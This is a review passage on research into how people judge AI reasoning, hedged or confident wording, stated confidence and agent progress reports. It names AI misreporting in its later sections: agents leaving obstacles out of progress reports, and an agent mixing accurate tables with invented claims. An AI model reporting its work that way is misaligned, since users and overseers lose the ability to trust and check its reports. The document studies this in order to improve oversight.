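The researchers started with sound reasoning and introduced three kinds of flaw by removing an important step, making one step contradict another, or adding a detail that was not in the picture or description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

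| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added flaw | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed missing steps much less often than contradictions or invented details, probably because an omission leaves no faulty text to point to. Trust fell slightly when a step was missing and much more with the other flaws. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention, in which case they were not careless to accept the reasoning.

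Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models and found that missing steps were the most common kind of error. Summaries are likely to make this problem worse because they have to leave steps out. The reader cannot tell whether the model skipped a step or the summary omitted it.

The verdict also influenced what people noticed. When the reasoning had no added flaw, 4% of people reported an error if the verdict matched the benchmark's answer, compared with 27% if it did not. That is partly reasonable, because an argument for a wrong conclusion probably has something wrong with it. But people were also less likely to catch real flaws when the verdict matched. They noticed a missing step 31% of the time, compared with 48% when the verdict did not match.

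Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning by adding words such as "might" and "perhaps", or "definitely" and "obvious". They set the tone at random, so it carried no information about errors.

| Tone of the reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

A confident tone significantly reduced the number of errors people reported but left trust unchanged. This suggests that a model's style can affect how carefully people read without increasing their trust in it.

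Park and colleagues interpret the result as worse error detection, but it may partly be a change in response bias. The three rates for tone average 46%, close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%), so they appear to include false alarms about sound reasoning. In ordinary use, either worse detection or a shift in bias would let more flawed reasoning pass.

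A warning about missing steps might help more than a change of tone, but automatic checkers have some of the same trouble people do in spotting them. When the researchers asked a model only whether the reasoning contained an error, it caught 31% of the omissions. With definitions of the three kinds of flaw, it caught 79% and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound examples. When they told it to look specifically for missing premises, it caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound examples. Displaying those warnings would give users real information about a chatbot's reasoning, but so many false alarms could teach users to ignore the warnings.

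## What machines say about their own certainty and progress

Machines can also report their state in ordinary sentences. "I'm not sure, but" reports uncertainty, "I checked the file" reports an action, and "I'm done" reports that a task is complete. A percentage, a log entry or a full progress bar could give the same information more plainly. The first-person wording also suggests a speaker who has doubts, looks at things and decides when to stop.

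### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

A researcher can change the form of a sentence while keeping its message nearly constant by replacing a few words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this in an experiment with 404 people, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and could search the web. Most also saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources. Four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong.

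The AI's answers to 104 participants contained no hedges. For 92 others, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another 94 saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", on half the answers. The remaining 114 had no AI.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
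| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and confidence in its answers compared with no hedges, and they raised accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges shifted each measure the same way as first-person hedges did, but not significantly.

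In a direct comparison, first-person hedges led to 2.8 points less agreement and 4.9 points more accuracy than impersonal ones. Chance could explain both differences, so the experiment doesn't establish that the first person works better, but it could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

The only significant difference between the wordings was that people were 0.45 points less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person. This is contrary to the usual worry that humanlike cues make a system more attractive. The first-person hedges also didn't make the system seem more human, with average ratings of human likeness between 3.0 and 3.1 out of five in all three groups that used the AI.

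The two hedges may also mean slightly different things to users. Kim and colleagues asked participants why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. In the first-person group, 21% cited the system's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, which more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. While "It's not clear" suggests that nobody knows the answer, "I'm not sure" leaves open the possibility that a better source does, which gives users a reason to look elsewhere.

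How certain a phrase sounds probably affects reliance far more than whether it uses "I". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. The rate was 4% for both "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's". It was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", and 92% for both "I'm completely sure it's" and "With high certainty it's".

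### Hedges placed at random

Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong. They also separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones in an exploratory analysis. The acceptance rates below follow from their accuracy figures, and d′ follows from the acceptance rates.

| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
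|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

Within each group, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers were hedged, but also fewer right ones, so overreliance fell and underreliance rose. They did not clearly get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is mainly a shift in response bias, as one would expect from an uninformative cue.

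The first-person group also accepted fewer of the *unhedged* wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge (56% compared with 67%), possibly because seeing occasional doubt encouraged them to check everything more carefully. The impersonal group showed no such effect on wrong answers, but this difference is tentative and needs replication before anyone attributes it to the pronoun.

Random hedges were useful here partly because the AI was wrong half the time. A first-person hedge prevented about 8.4 mistakes for every 100 wrong answers and caused about 3.0 for every 100 right ones. At those rates, it would cause more mistakes than it prevented if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time. The threshold for the impersonal hedge is about 57%.

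Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a design guidance page that draws on this experiment, gives "I am 60% confident that…" as an example of a first-person hedge and warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire. An advantage of using a number is that a developer can check whether about 60% of the answers with that phrase are right.

### Hedges that follow real errors

The value of a hedge as a warning depends on how much more often hedged answers are wrong:

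warning value = error rate of hedged answers − error rate of unhedged answers

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, this value was zero on average. It is much higher for a voice that rises only on wrong advice, like SAM's, and words can work in the same way.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether wording can convey a model's internal confidence, the probability the model assigns to its answer. In their experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the model's internal confidence.

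People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then varied the opening words to express low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

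These models are now old, and they were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, which the researchers chose to cover a wide range of confidence. People may overestimate a current chatbot by much less. The benefit of matching a model's wording to its confidence should last longer, provided that confidence predicts its errors well.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether people would accept an AI model's moves in a puzzle task. A person who could see a target pattern had told GPT-4.1 which piece to place, and the model had chosen from 24 similar pieces that the person could not see. The study's 210 participants read records of these exchanges and decided whether they would accept each move. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

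One group of participants saw the model's original message, which was often vague. A second group also saw a precise description of the piece the model had placed. The third and fourth groups saw the description with identically worded hedges, but on different moves. For the third group, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. For the fourth, a hedge appeared when the model reported high uncertainty about which piece the person meant. A fifth group saw the original message and the board.

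| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 |
| Precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 |
| Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 |

Perfectly targeted hedges helped people about as much as seeing the board, but the same words helped little when they followed the model's own uncertainty. People discriminated less well with the uncertainty-based hedges than with the description alone, although chance could explain that difference.

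The model's uncertainty was a poor guide because it missed a common kind of error. It rose when instructions were vague, but hardly changed when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one. The model often chose a look-alike with almost as much confidence as it would have had in the right piece. Of the hedges based on its uncertainty, 69% fell on wrong moves, but about 64% of all moves were wrong, so random hedges would have done nearly as well. The model's hedges also made people less likely to accept right moves, from 87% without a hedge to 49% for the same moves with one.

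### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Newer models seem to state their confidence more accurately, but models vary widely. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models to identify AI-made portraits and state their confidence. Most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, averaged 87.5% confidence with 58.3% accuracy. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence exceeded its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points below its accuracy. Models still made some errors with high stated confidence.

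Newer models do not always state their confidence more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous generation. Larger models did better than smaller ones within each generation.

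*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that verdicts fit stated confidence better in recent proprietary models than in earlier models. This fit is a weaker property than calibration, because a model can consistently state high confidence in a wrong verdict.

A model's average confidence can also match its accuracy without helping users find the errors, as with the random figures that Wolff's robot gave.

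In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) reports that agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, expressed the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The agents answered questions about a folder of financial documents, many of which were irrelevant. On questions that required five linked look-ups, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71% across six models. There were only seven such questions, each asked three times, and some of the paper's conclusions depend on how the automatic grader marked the answers.

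Stated confidence can also mislead people who compare models. In a separate chart-reading test, Sánchez found that average stated confidence was almost identical for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about 98%, but their accuracy was 97% and 84%, respectively.

### When "confident" sounds like "checked"

Users interpret a chatbot's stated confidence in different ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

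Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong. Most versions indicated high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answer was right, with a label, a speech bubble, a percentage or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree".

Signals of high confidence raised ratings of accuracy slightly, from 3.62 to 3.77 out of five. The researchers found no evidence that this effect differed between right and wrong answers. The form of the signal made no significant difference to the ratings. The experiment extends Kim and colleagues' work on confidence signals but does not replicate their comparison of pronouns. Only the drug answer expressed doubt in the first person ("not all the sources I checked agree"), and no participant saw an impersonal version of that sentence.

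On average, people still rated answers marked as low-confidence above the middle of the scale. They were judging a single screenshot with nothing at stake and had no chance to learn whether the signal was reliable. A hedge might have more influence on someone about to take the drug.

Information about uncertainty can discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who saw uncertainty about the relations within an answer clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They said they relied more on the AI, although they did not agree with it more often. Uncertainty marked on individual words or word fragments did increase agreement. People may treat a detailed display of uncertainty as a substitute for their own checking, which is reasonable only if the display flags most errors.

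### Progress reports that leave things out

Agents can work for hours with nobody watching, so the user may see only the final report. "I checked the file" and "I'm done" are claims about what happened, and their accuracy doesn't depend on how confident they sound.

A report with no false statements can still mislead if it leaves out an obstacle that blocked the work, such as a missing file. Such omissions make an agent appear to fail less often, but they also make its "I'm done" less trustworthy. Suppose an agent meets a serious obstacle in 10 of 100 tasks. If it discloses nine of them, 91 of its reports mention no obstacle, and one of those (1.1%) hides a problem. If it discloses only five, 95 reports mention no obstacle, and five of those (5.3%) hide a problem.

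A plainer style would not solve this. "Task complete: 12 files updated" is just as misleading as a friendly message if the agent missed a thirteenth file that needed updating. Omissions may also be harder to spot than false statements, as was the case with missing steps in reasoning traces.

Specific details help more. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, the original messages were in effect short progress reports, saying for example that the model had placed a piece at the top left. People accepted these reports almost equally often for right and wrong moves. When the message also described the piece, people could compare the description with the instruction, and they accepted far fewer wrong moves even though the model sounded no less confident.

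But people can't check details when they have nothing to compare them with. Sánchez describes an incident where an agent running Claude Fable 5 combined accurate tables of numbers with invented claims about structure. The accurate numbers could have made the invented claims look better supported. Sánchez therefore recommends a "receipt" for each claim, a link to the evidence behind it. For an agent's work, this could be the file it opened or the output of the test it ran. A receipt lets the user check what the agent reports, but to find omissions, the user also needs a list of what the agent was supposed to do.

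### When people check

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 user replies from real conversations with chatbots, each responding to an answer that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified each reply as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

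Uncertain wording was only weakly associated with replies that checked or challenged the answer. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. Both ratios were over 20% higher after the chatbot suggested verifying the answer. After a refusal, the checking ratio was 83% higher and the challenging ratio was more than twice as high.

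Users' responses to uncertainty also varied with the task. In technical help conversations, users checked more but challenged less when the answer expressed uncertainty. The subject, purpose and stage of a conversation predicted the user's reply slightly better than the answer's features did, though neither predicted it well.

These associations don't show that hedges cause people to check, because chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, which users would be more likely to check anyway. Kim and colleagues added hedges at random, which gives better evidence about cause. In their first-person group, people reported basing their answer on their own web search 34% of the time when the AI hedged and 23% when it did not.

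Many answers also give users little they can check. Biswas and Lin found language that invoked research, experts or another authority, such as "according to the official notice", in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. Their detector was imperfect, and the records did not include every source that users could see. Even so, such phrases were far more common than links and rarely appeared with them.

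The transcripts don't show how much users trust the chatbot. Someone who moves on without comment may believe the answer, may not care whether it is right, or may have opened another tab to check it. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users and found that looking up more information online was among the most common ways of checking, while asking the chatbot about its confidence ranked near the bottom. One of the most common kinds of checking is therefore largely missing from the conversations, and a user who seems to accept everything may be more careful than one who keeps asking the chatbot whether it is sure.
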